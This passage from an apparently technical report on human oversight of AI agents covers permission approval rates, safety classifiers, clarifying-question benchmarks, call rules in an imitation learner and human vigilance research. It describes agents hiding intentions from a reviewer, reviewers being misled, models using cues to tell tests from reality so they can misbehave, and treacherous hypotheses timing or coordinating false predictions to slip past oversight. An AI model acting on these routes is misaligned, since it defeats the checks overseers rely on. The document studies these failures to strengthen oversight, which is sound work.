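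Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's engineering account, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. But they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

If only 3% of commands are unacceptable, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve without reading. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, somebody has to include commands known to be bad among those being reviewed.

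Users also loosen the fixed lists. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had added a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with "python", which removes most of the protection because a Python program can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules, so those commands still go to the classifier.

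### When a classifier answers the requests

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of their reviewer with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Calls to the user therefore fell from 720 to three, and coverage rose from 92.8% to 99.97%. The exact ratios depend on the work and the settings.

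A user never sees the 713 approvals, so she learns of a wrong one only from its effects. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial test cases to estimate how often the reviewer misses something. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went too far in trying to help, and 99.3% of those in which text planted by an attacker led the agent to run hostile code or send data out. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers managed to mislead the reviewer. It also does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

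Anthropic tested its two-stage classifier on 10,000 real commands from employees. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full classifier let through about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic accepts that someone who carefully reads every command may be less safe using the classifier instead.

Most people do not seem to read that carefully. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. The outcomes were:

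| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Asking these testers about everything the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more commands. This is strong evidence against routine approval as a safeguard, but the testers weren't protecting their own files, and a developer who could lose a real database might look harder.

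The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking for permission, but he worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work or habits may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

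### Whether models ask about the right things

An agent that asks about everything never misses a necessary question, so a fair test must also count unneeded ones. *When and What to Ask* (2026) measures how often a model asks about vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly. A model that always asks would score 100% on vague tasks and 0% on clear ones. The paper also counts cases where a model keeps asking after the user has settled every point. *LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks with details removed, flags questions that repeat earlier ones or whose answers are already in the instructions.

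*AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs cases where an agent should ask with versions of the same cases where it should act. Its review of earlier work suggests that models tend to ask too little. In one test, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. In another, ten models asked too few questions, and this got worse as the conversation went on.

A question can also be relevant to the task but useless, if no answer would change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or routing vehicles. The agent received a request and incomplete records. A language model playing the operator knew the missing facts and answered only questions about specific objects.

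Software measured how much each missing fact mattered by its regret, which is the loss still possible under the safest plan when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. If the same plan is best either way, regret is zero and the question isn't worth asking. If the best route is 100 kilometres long without a new constraint and 120 kilometres with it, regret is 0.20.

The regret of a missing fact depends on what else the agent has found out. In one task, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that has learned all the other missing facts. Between the same two agents, the regret of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from zero to 0.141. A fixed list of important questions would therefore miss some useful ones.

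Many of the facts that mattered had a lookalike that left the best plan unchanged, such as a return time for vehicle 2. Three of the four models asked questions regularly, and they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the lookalikes. Across all four models, the first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact from the start.

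Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On a group of 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and still obtained only 37% of the facts that mattered. Some of the misses may come from the rules of the test, under which "any other constraints?" got no useful answer, though a real dispatcher might well have given one.

Simulated users can make agents look better than they are. When 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted the simulated operator in their main tests to behave more like the people.

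*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 74 web tasks reworded by simulated users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise. Average task completion across nine models fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the reworded ones. This kind of change in instructions breaks a conformal guarantee, because a threshold set on the original instructions would not have covered these users.

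The agents could ask up to five questions per run, but only 24% of the 609 questions they asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Better questions would have fixed only part of the problem. Among the runs that scored lower than with the original instruction, 17% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 60% of these runs, the agent acted on what the user said and still got something wrong.

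Li and colleagues then required one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion rate on the reworded tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so the extra questions did not help. When the model was given the original instruction, its rate on tasks that required an action, such as sending an email, fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. The simulated user had answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction, and the score measured only how well the model carried out the instruction. With a real user, those constraints might have been worth knowing.

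The scoring also counted some correct stops as failures. In 11.2% of the runs that lost points, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent had stopped before the final step. Training an agent on this score would teach it not to wait for approval.

### Sending labels to people or to a model

A developer can use the same kind of rule to divide preference labelling between a model and people. In preference labelling, a rater picks the better of two answers, and the labels help to train another model. With KnowNo's method and a threshold of 0.30, if the labelling model gives the two answers 0.80 and 0.20, only one passes the threshold, so the model labels the pair. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.40, both pass, so the pair goes to a person. The developer would need past pairs with human labels to set the threshold. Dividing the work by confidence worked well in Jain and colleagues'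 fact-checking, where there is a right answer.

When a model predicts a close split in people's preferences between two answers, the split can reflect either the model's ignorance or real disagreement among people. The threshold sends both kinds of pair to a person. A single human label is very informative if 95% of people would choose the first answer, but it is close to a coin toss if people are evenly divided. To tell these pairs apart, the developer needs several people to label some of the same ones. The developer also needs to send some randomly chosen pairs to people, to catch those on which the model is confidently wrong.

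## Predicting when the next call will come

A call rule determines whether the system calls a human now. Planning a night shift, or deciding whether there is time for lunch, requires forecasting calls further ahead, and the accuracy of that forecast depends on what information the forecaster has.

The operator who plans the staffing can inspect the system. With the imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed, the operator can read the posterior, the full history and α, the cut-off that determines which models of the expert the imitator still uses. The operator may also know about upcoming events, such as a data migration on Thursday.

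The human on duty usually sees only the calls that reach her. She doesn't know θ, the probability of a call, but she may have noticed what kinds of cases tend to lead to one, and she knows better than anyone how she would answer.

The last possible forecaster is one of the learner's own hypotheses about the expert. In this design, each hypothesis is a program that takes the entire history as input, including the record of who chose each past action. Such a program could estimate the chance of a call and let the estimate affect its predictions. It can't know the outcome, because the imitator collects the predictions and calculates θ from them before making the random draw. To get θ exactly, the program would also have to run all the other hypotheses, so it could probably only estimate θ.

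### From this step to the next

The current θ can be calculated from the posterior and the history, which determine it completely. A later θ also depends on whether the imitator calls on the human before then, what the human answers, and which situations arise.

The earlier example with four models and α = 0.05 had a θ of 0.4. Suppose the lightest model, M4, gives actions A and B equal probability. There is a 60% chance that the imitator doesn't call, which leaves the posterior unchanged. If it does call, the models' weighted prediction gives an 83% chance that the expert chooses A. Choosing A would lower θ to 0.1, while choosing B would leave it at 0.4. The chance that θ falls is therefore 0.4 × 0.83, or 0.332, and the forecast for the next time the same situation comes up is 0.668 × 0.4 + 0.332 × 0.1, or about 0.30. This forecast is an average, since θ will be either 0.4 or 0.1.

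That calculation assumes the same situation will come up again. The imitator can't predict when, because it learns only how the expert chooses and has no model of the world. Cohen and colleagues point out that an imitator doesn't need to learn how its environment works. Anyone who wants a forecast has to add knowledge of the environment.

In the simulated travel agency, θ is zero when no client asks for a restaurant, because all the models predict that there is nothing to do. At the first request, θ is close to one. All 531,441 models are still under consideration, and for each of the four features, some of them predict that the agent always answers yes. The lowest probability that any model gives to a combination containing a "no" is therefore zero. Four yeses is the only combination with a lowest probability above zero. That probability is (1/3)⁴, or 1/81, which leaves 80/81 for a call.

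Cohen and colleagues published the posterior after 1,000 steps of one run. With their α of 10⁻¹⁴, it implies these values of θ:

| Request at step 1,000 | θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| From the first client | 0.44 |
| From the second client | 0.63 |
| From the third client | 0.86 |

The first client asks most often, so the imitator has learned most about that client's tastes. Someone who knows how often each client asks, but not who is asking now, would put the chance of a call at 0.20. Someone who can see the request can use that client's row of the table instead. The average for the whole experiment, 487 calls in 32,768 steps, would give a forecast of 0.015, which is too low by a factor of almost 14 this early in the run.

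### One expected call in fifty steps

Two systems can call equally often on average and still differ greatly in how predictable their calls are. Suppose each averages one call over the next 50 steps. The first has a θ of 0.02 at every step, so the chance of at least one call is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The second has a θ of 0.2 on five steps that anyone can recognise, such as those that touch the payroll folder, and zero on the other 45. Its chance of at least one call is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

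An operator staffing one of these systems will hardly notice the difference, because the expected number of calls is the same and the chance of two or more is 26% in both. The difference is large for the human on duty. With the first system, any five steps she picks have only a 10% chance of containing a call. With the second, every possible call falls within the five payroll steps, so she knows when to watch for one and when she can stop.

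The operator does need to know the pattern when many systems share a calendar. A hundred systems of the first kind produce about two calls per step throughout. A hundred of the second kind, all reaching payroll at the same time, produce about 20 calls per step for five steps and none at other steps.

Being able to predict when a call will come doesn't mean being able to predict the answer. When two models of equal weight assign probability 1 to different actions, the imitator is sure to call, but nobody can tell which answer the expert will give. Triggered calls tend to be like this because disagreement about the answer causes them. With random calls, the answer can be predictable even though the timing isn't. For example, the draw might pick out a command to list the files in a folder, which everyone knows the supervisor will approve.

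### Making a forecast and scoring it

One way to forecast calls is to run a copy of the learner forward:

1. Copy the current posterior and history.
2. Pick one hypothesis about the expert at random, according to the posterior weights, and let it answer every call in this run.
3. Draw new situations from a model of the world, apply the call rule to each, and update the posterior after each answer.
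4. Repeat this perhaps a thousand times and count the runs in which a call falls within the period of interest.

Each run should use a single hypothesis to generate all of the simulated expert's answers. If the hypothesis changed from one answer to the next, her habits would keep changing, the posterior would settle too slowly, and the forecast would contain too many calls.

A simulation is only as good as its model of the world, and it too relies on realizability, because the simulated answers come from the learner's own hypotheses. Another difficulty came up in the discussion below michaelcohen's forum post. Vanessa Kosoy had suggested training a predictor in many artificial environments and checking that it hardly ever makes false predictions there. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that a model with access to internet text could tell what year it was, or whether anyone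 had factored a particular very large number, and use that to decide when to misbehave. Kosoy replied that the model couldn't tell the environments apart if the real one came from the same distribution as the artificial ones. Hubinger doubted that this assumption would hold in practice.

The objection was about safety checks, but it applies equally to forecasts. If a hypothesis predicts the expert perfectly until it receives a cue that the simulation lacks, the simulation will show no disagreement, and the forecast will miss the call that the cue triggers in reality.

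The other way is to train a classifier on past calls. Each training example records the kind of task, the time since the last call and perhaps the recent values of θ at one moment in the log, along with whether a call followed within, say, 50 steps. This method requires no model of the world and works even when nobody can inspect the system's call rule. An experienced human on duty makes similar predictions intuitively.

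The classifier learns from a log that dates from when the learner knew less. Many of the old calls settled a question for good, so a classifier that treats them as likely to recur will forecast too many calls. The log also has no examples of new situations, which are a common cause of triggered calls. The operator should train the classifier on recent data and test it on data from a later period.

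Either forecast has to beat a simple baseline that gives every step the same probability, the recent share of steps with a call. The Brier score is a suitable measure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a call counts as 1 and no call as 0, so lower scores are better.

In the payroll example, the constant forecast of 0.02 has an expected score of 0.0196. A forecaster who knows θ exactly forecasts 0.2 on the five payroll steps and zero elsewhere, for an expected score of 0.0160. This is only an 18% improvement, and no forecaster can do better because the draw itself is random. In the other example, where θ is 0.02 throughout, the constant forecast is the best possible.

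A small gain over the constant forecast may therefore be the largest possible. An operator who logs θ can check this afterwards by averaging θ × (1 − θ) over the period, which gives the expected score of a forecast made with perfect knowledge of θ. If the actual forecast scores close to that average, a more sophisticated method won't help.

### What the theorems leave open

The ceiling on the expected sum of θ³ still allows many calls. In the earlier example, where θ is 1/√t at step t, the cubes add up to only about 2.6, but the expected number of calls in the first million steps is 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 and so on, or about 2,000. Nearly 200 of these fall in the first 10,000 steps and about ten in the last 10,000.

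Very different patterns can have the same sum of cubes. If θ stayed at about 0.0138 for the whole million steps, the sum would again be 2.6, with nearly 13,800 expected calls. At the other extreme, three steps with a θ of about 0.95 would produce the entire sum on their own.

The ceiling limits how often θ can be high. With a sum of 2.6, θ can reach 0.5 on at most 20 steps and 0.1 on at most about 2,600. It doesn't determine when those steps occur, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A system could run for a million steps without a call, then make two calls that were certain to happen, and remain within the limit. The theorem also concerns an average over possible histories, so a particular run can exceed the limit.

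A quiet period doesn't tighten the guarantee much either. In the travel agency, even if the true model later had all the weight, restarting the calculation from there would only reduce the limit on the sum from about 2 × 10⁵⁰ to about 6 × 10⁴⁴. The theorem supports expecting calls to become rarer in the long run, but an operator filling next week's rota needs a short-term forecast, which it doesn't provide.

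The theory is more precise about θ, the chance of a call at the present step. If the true model is among the kept ones, θ equals the total amount by which the imitator's action probabilities fall short of the expert's. If they fall short by 0.3, the chance of a call is 0.3. The protection comes from this link between disagreement and calls, so no one has to foresee the disagreement.

### Can a hypothesis gain by choosing its moment?

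Because the theorem doesn't specify when calls will occur, it might seem that a treacherous hypothesis could predict the expert accurately for years and hold back its false prediction until calls had become rare and nobody expected one.

Koen Holtman worried on the Alignment Forum that the promise of diminishing calls meant the true model might drop out of consideration over time. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen, replied that calls would become infrequent but "they will still be well-timed". The system needs no calls while the treacherous hypotheses match the expert, however long that lasts, and it calls when one of them departs from the expert because the disagreement triggers the call.

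The formulas support Cohen, provided the true model is still among the kept ones. Suppose the expert would certainly choose A. If a kept hypothesis gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, θ is 0.1, and the imitator chooses A the rest of the time. If the hypothesis gives B all the probability, θ is 1, and the imitator never chooses B on its own in either case.

Waiting doesn't weaken this protection. The posterior changes only when the expert answers a call, so every hypothesis, including the true model, keeps its weight through a quiet period, even one of a million steps. Only the opportunities in the world and the operator's settings can change in the meantime.

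A treacherous hypothesis can still have a small influence by favouring one of the expert's usual actions over another. Suppose she chooses A and B half the time each, and the hypothesis predicts 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.5, and calls her with probability 0.2. Including her answers to those calls, A happens 40% of the time and B 60%. Cohen described this as making the best of a bad situation, but the hypothesis tends to lose weight as she answers. Relative to the true model, its weight is multiplied by 0.6 when she answers A and by 1.4 when she answers B, so one answer of each kind leaves it with 84% of its original weight.

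#### The counting argument

Paul Christiano's objection extends his argument about people who can answer only a billion calls. Since calls involve chance, he imagined two billion competent treacherous hypotheses. At least one of the two billion best opportunities must have no more than a one-half chance of a call. A competent hypothesis could strike then, so the expected harm is at least half that of the two-billionth-best opportunity.

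Christiano acknowledged that this argument was not fully formal, in particular because it assumes that no single hypothesis has much influence on whether the system calls. Cohen's imitator doesn't meet that assumption, since one kept hypothesis can force a call by itself, however many others agree with the expert. Cohen stressed that the hypotheses make their predictions first and the call rule then responds, so the system doesn't have to guess in advance which moments are among the billion most dangerous. Many moments have a low θ, but a hypothesis that made a false prediction at one of them would immediately raise θ.

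The imitator has no limit of a billion calls, so if two billion hypotheses err at two billion different moments, it calls up to two billion times. Christiano's warning therefore applies to anyone who caps the number of calls, while Cohen's reply holds if a human answers all of them. They differ on whether so many separate errors are likely, and on how to measure the burden of the calls. Cohen said he cared about the long-run share of steps with a call, not the total, so he could count it as a success if false predictions still led to calls but came late enough. He also pointed out that the number of treacherous hypotheses matters more here than their weight, because a single hypothesis with a thousand times the weight of the true one takes only one call to expose.

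#### What α decides

The reply about good timing depends on α. If α is low enough to keep the true model, no moment is much better than another. If α is too high, the kept hypotheses may all make the same false prediction with θ at zero, as in Holtman's example of ten billion models.

Cohen reasoned that a treacherous hypothesis should wait if the true model seems likely to drop out. Otherwise, it can make small shifts like the one from A to B, or wait in case the operators raise α. Other hypotheses might err first and cause so many calls that somebody quietly raises it "after the billionth query". Cohen doubted that any hypothesis would go first, since the others would get the benefit. He also thought that they could soon infer from the pattern of past calls that α was too low for them to succeed.

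Hubinger thought the hypotheses might coordinate by all imitating the expert until the true model no longer counted, then departing from her together. Cohen answered that this would never happen if α was low enough, and wouldn't take long if α was high. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested a hypothesis might sacrifice itself if it would rather see a similar hypothesis succeed than have the whole experiment shut down. Cohen accepted this was possible but expected such hypotheses to have little weight, because most would see hardly any value in a world that another had shaped.

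This means operators will be most tempted to raise α when calls are most frequent, because raising it appears to save staff time. Doing so weakens the only part of the design that makes the timing of a false prediction unimportant.

The operator also cannot count on correcting the mistake later, because a call protects the expert only if it comes before the action. Cohen had said that wrong hypotheses disappear from the posterior once they make an error. Holtman replied with a case in which α is too high and the first joint error kills the expert. The imitator calls afterwards, nobody answers, and it records the silence as her choice. From then on, the posterior favours hypotheses that predicted she would do nothing.

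#### How plausible such hypotheses are

This dispute matters only if treacherous hypotheses have enough weight to be kept. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that these hypotheses don't. The paper doesn't analyse calls or α, but it does argue against a 2016 argument of Christiano's about well-timed mistakes.

Christiano imagined a hypothesis in which intelligent beings in some simulated world broadcast a copy of human behaviour. They hope a predictor will give weight to their broadcast, so that they can later slip in a false output that serves their interests. To reproduce the data, they have to pick out our world from the many that might be worth influencing.

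Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis leaves out the beings and picks from the same set of worlds directly. It explains the data equally well and contains no one with a reason to insert mistakes. If describing the beings and their scheme took 20 bits, for example, a learner that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length would give the simpler hypothesis about a million times the weight. Cohen and Hutter don't give a figure, and they report that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

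If they are right, treacherous hypotheses will be rare among the kept ones, and Christiano's count of a billion will not arise. Calls would then be less frequent, but the reasoning about when they come would not change. A very low α would still keep some hypotheses with a millionth of the true model's weight, as it did in the travel agency.

To wait for a good moment, a program inside a learner must represent a world that continues after its current prediction, and must represent its own effect on that world. Cohen and Hutter argue that training on human behaviour gives it no reason to do so, because it never observes its outputs changing anything. This argument is persuasive for a learner that trains on a fixed record of what people did, but less so for an imitator that acts, calls on a human and keeps learning, because that imitator's history includes which actions it chose and what happened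 next.

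## How people behave when they expect a call, or do not

The chance that a person is right, e, can depend on whether she expects a call, and this can change whether the call is worth making. Most of the evidence on this comes from radar rooms, airports and hospitals, with much less from people who supervise AI.

### Attention when little happens

In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

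Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two explanations of the decrement that researchers have debated since the 1960s. The observer may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or she may start to demand stronger evidence before she reports one. Suppose each moment leaves her with an impression whose strength follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 when nothing has happened and 2 when there is a signal. If she reports everything above 1, she misses 16% of the signals and raises a false alarm at 16% of the empty moments. If she raises her threshold to 1.5, she misses 31% and her false alarms fall to 7%, although her ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decrement is this kind of shift in threshold, caused by motivation and effort.

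It is not clear how far the decrement occurs in real work, where a miss has consequences. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 studies of vigilance but only four in real workplaces, and the results of those four conflict. The wartime radar study found a decrement, but a later study of 16 radar operators did not. In a study of airport baggage screening, screeners who worked for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

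Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The share of cancers they caught did not change as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, so the drop can't have come from easier cases being at the end.

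A Norwegian study does show a small loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. They estimated that a radiologist caught 88.6% of cancers at the tenth position in a batch and 85.9% at the 150th. They counted a miss only if the other radiologist caught the cancer, whereas the English study also included cancers found in the next three years. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because the two programmes balance misses against false alarms differently.

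These experts had something to judge every minute or so. The evidence is less reassuring for people who supervise a reliable machine and may have nothing to do for hours. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to monitor too little when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* offers the explanation that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours underestimate the chance of an error and come to feel that the system doesn't need their effort.

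However, mind wandering may not explain how automation's reliability affects the people supervising it. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* had 16 volunteers supervise automation of varying reliability, with the hypothesis that their minds would wander more when it was more reliable. According to the paper's title, mind wandering was independent of reliability, though 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

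### How much warning a person needs

Under a call rule, the human can stop watching altogether, but she then has to return to the task when called, as a driver does after a takeover request from an automated car. The time she needs varies each time, so a warning based on the average will often be too short. Suppose, with invented figures, that the time drivers need to regain control is normally distributed, with a mean of five seconds and a standard deviation of two. Half of them would not be ready after a five-second warning. For 95% to be ready, the warning would have to come about 8.3 seconds before they must take over. A designer would have to measure the real figures for the task and the people concerned.

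*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports that some driving systems also hand back control when they detect that the driver has become inattentive. The paper recommends that a system hand over when it estimates that it is less reliable than the human, which is the comparison learning to defer makes between p and e. By that rule, inattention is a reason not to hand over, because it lowers e. Disengaging may still make sense to force drivers to stay alert, but the immediate call then goes to a person who is unlikely to handle it well. The system may also be wrong about the driver's attention, since drivers can fool a steering-wheel sensor by placing an object on the wheel.

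Where the case can wait, the mammogram data give some idea of how a person works just after a break. The English experts took an average of 73.7 seconds over the first woman's mammograms after a break and 64.4 seconds over the twentieth. After at least eight hours away, they recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the figures were 4.7% and 3.2%, so a short break restored much of the initial caution. Somebody who receives one call a day is always on her first case, so if the pattern carries over to other work, she will take longer and raise an alarm more readily than someone who has already worked through many cases.

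### When bad cases are rare

Calls can be frequent while cases that deserve refusal are rare. Psychologists have studied this situation with visual search tasks, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the image, unlike Mackworth's clock hand, stays in view until the searcher moves on. The searcher therefore can't miss the target just by glancing away.

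People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues were the first to measure this effect, as summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When they reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. Later researchers found the same effect with letters, skin lesions, mammograms and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the frequency of targets in real cancer and airport baggage screening well below 1%.

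A searcher doesn't have to be lazy for this to happen. Take the observer whose impressions average 0 without a target and 2 with one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off that minimises her expected errors is

1 + ½ × ln((1 − π) / π),

where π is the share of cases with a target. When π is 50%, the cut-off is 1 and she misses 16% of targets. When π is 1%, the cut-off rises to 3.3 and she misses 90%, yet she makes fewer errors in total than she would with the old cut-off. To justify keeping the cut-off at 1, a miss has to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A supervisor who approves agents' commands may well face costs that unequal, but nothing in a long run of harmless commands reminds her of it.

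The shift in cut-off is probably not the only reason people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a motor habit in which people get used to pressing "absent" and press it too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

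The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Money helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but when rarity and reward conflicted, rarity influenced them more.

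The call rule determines how rare bad cases are among the ones a person sees. Suppose a system makes ten triggered calls a day and five of them concern bad actions. If the designer adds 90 random calls, of which about one in a hundred concerns a bad action, the share of bad cases drops from 50% to about 6%. The random calls are meant to reveal errors that the call rule misses, but they may also make the person worse at spotting both those errors and the ones the rule catches. This is an inference from research on visual search, and the size of the effect could be quite different for commands, because whether a command is dangerous often depends on what it would do to files the person can't see.

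### When calls are frequent

Frequent calls can make answers routine. A person who has given the same reply fifty times may give it again before she has finished reading. Engineers worry about this when agents ask for permission. Users approve almost all of these requests, but we can't tell from approval rates alone whether they do so out of habit.

Breast screening gives a clearer view because researchers can find out later who had cancer. As the English experts read 200 women's mammograms, their average time on each woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Their answers became quicker and more uniform, as the idea of habit predicts. But they caught a steady share of cancers and sent fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore argue against limits on continuous reading time.

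The Norwegian readers also sped up, from a median of 35 seconds at the tenth position to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that the shorter reading time accounts for only 17% of the decline in the odds of catching a cancer. Forcing people to read more slowly might therefore recover little of it.

Speed is therefore a poor measure of carelessness, at least among specialists. This may be partly because experienced readers take in a lot at first glance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes sense an abnormality within a quarter of a second. A developer who approves shell commands may not have this skill, and the dangerous part of a long command can be hidden at the end.

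Measurements show that people become faster and more uniform with repetition. It is plausible, but not established, that habit also leads supervisors to approve dangerous commands they would otherwise have refused. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most failed to stop the dangerous commands, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of habit. An experimenter could isolate it by showing the same command to some people as their fifth request and to others as their hundredth.

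### What a call tells the human

A person who receives a triggered call learns that the system found the case difficult. Designers often estimate e from answers people gave while working alone. That estimate is wrong if people answer differently when they know a machine has passed them the case.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The model had to decide whether each photograph contained an animal, and it deferred on about 1%. In the study, 198 participants each judged 80 of these deferred photographs, chosen so that the model alone would be right on exactly half. Each photograph came with one of four messages, and the participants didn't know that the model had deferred on every photograph they saw.

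Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they inferred that the photograph was difficult, but they didn't measure effort or time. The difference is small but could change a decision. If the model's confidence is 0.60, under the optimal rule it would decide the case itself when the human's accuracy is 58.4% and call the human when it is 61.9%.

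Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their average accuracy, from 60.2% across the conditions that didn't show it to 57.8% across those that did. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain the imbalance by how often people already agreed with the model before they saw its answer. They agreed 69.6% of the time when the model was right, so the prediction could correct few of their answers. When it was wrong, they agreed only 44.9% of the time, so it could mislead them more often. People also followed the prediction more when they were less sure of themselves.

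Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of a much larger set of these photographs, so their overall accuracy would have badly overstated e here. The cases that reach the human are hard for the model, and they tend to be hard for people too.

Telling people that a model has deferred to them doesn't always help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For three of those six, the AI was likely to mislead about at least one condition. A randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid the doubtful predictions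 and displayed "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions with doubtful predictions.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients with the condition left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients without the condition treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding a bad prediction was better than showing it, but clinicians who knew that the model had deferred left more patients untreated than they did without any AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. Clinicians may also have given more weight to the conditions for which they could see a prediction. They also rated the cases as harder, averaging 1.27 on a scale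 from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI.

The increase in untreated patients was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work and two points among those who had. The experienced group also had more physicians, among other differences, so practice with the tool may not explain their smaller increase. The cases without AI always came first, which makes the comparison between cases with and without AI weaker than the one between the two random groups.

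The photographs raised a single question, which the model either answered or didn't, whereas the clinicians saw answers to some questions but not others. An overseer's call may be more like the clinical case. If the overseer approves of a command's purpose and refers only the folder to the supervisor, she may examine the purpose less carefully than if it had told her nothing. Neither experiment tested commands, but the clinical result is a reason to check for this effect before relying on partial calls.

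### An expert who changes during the day

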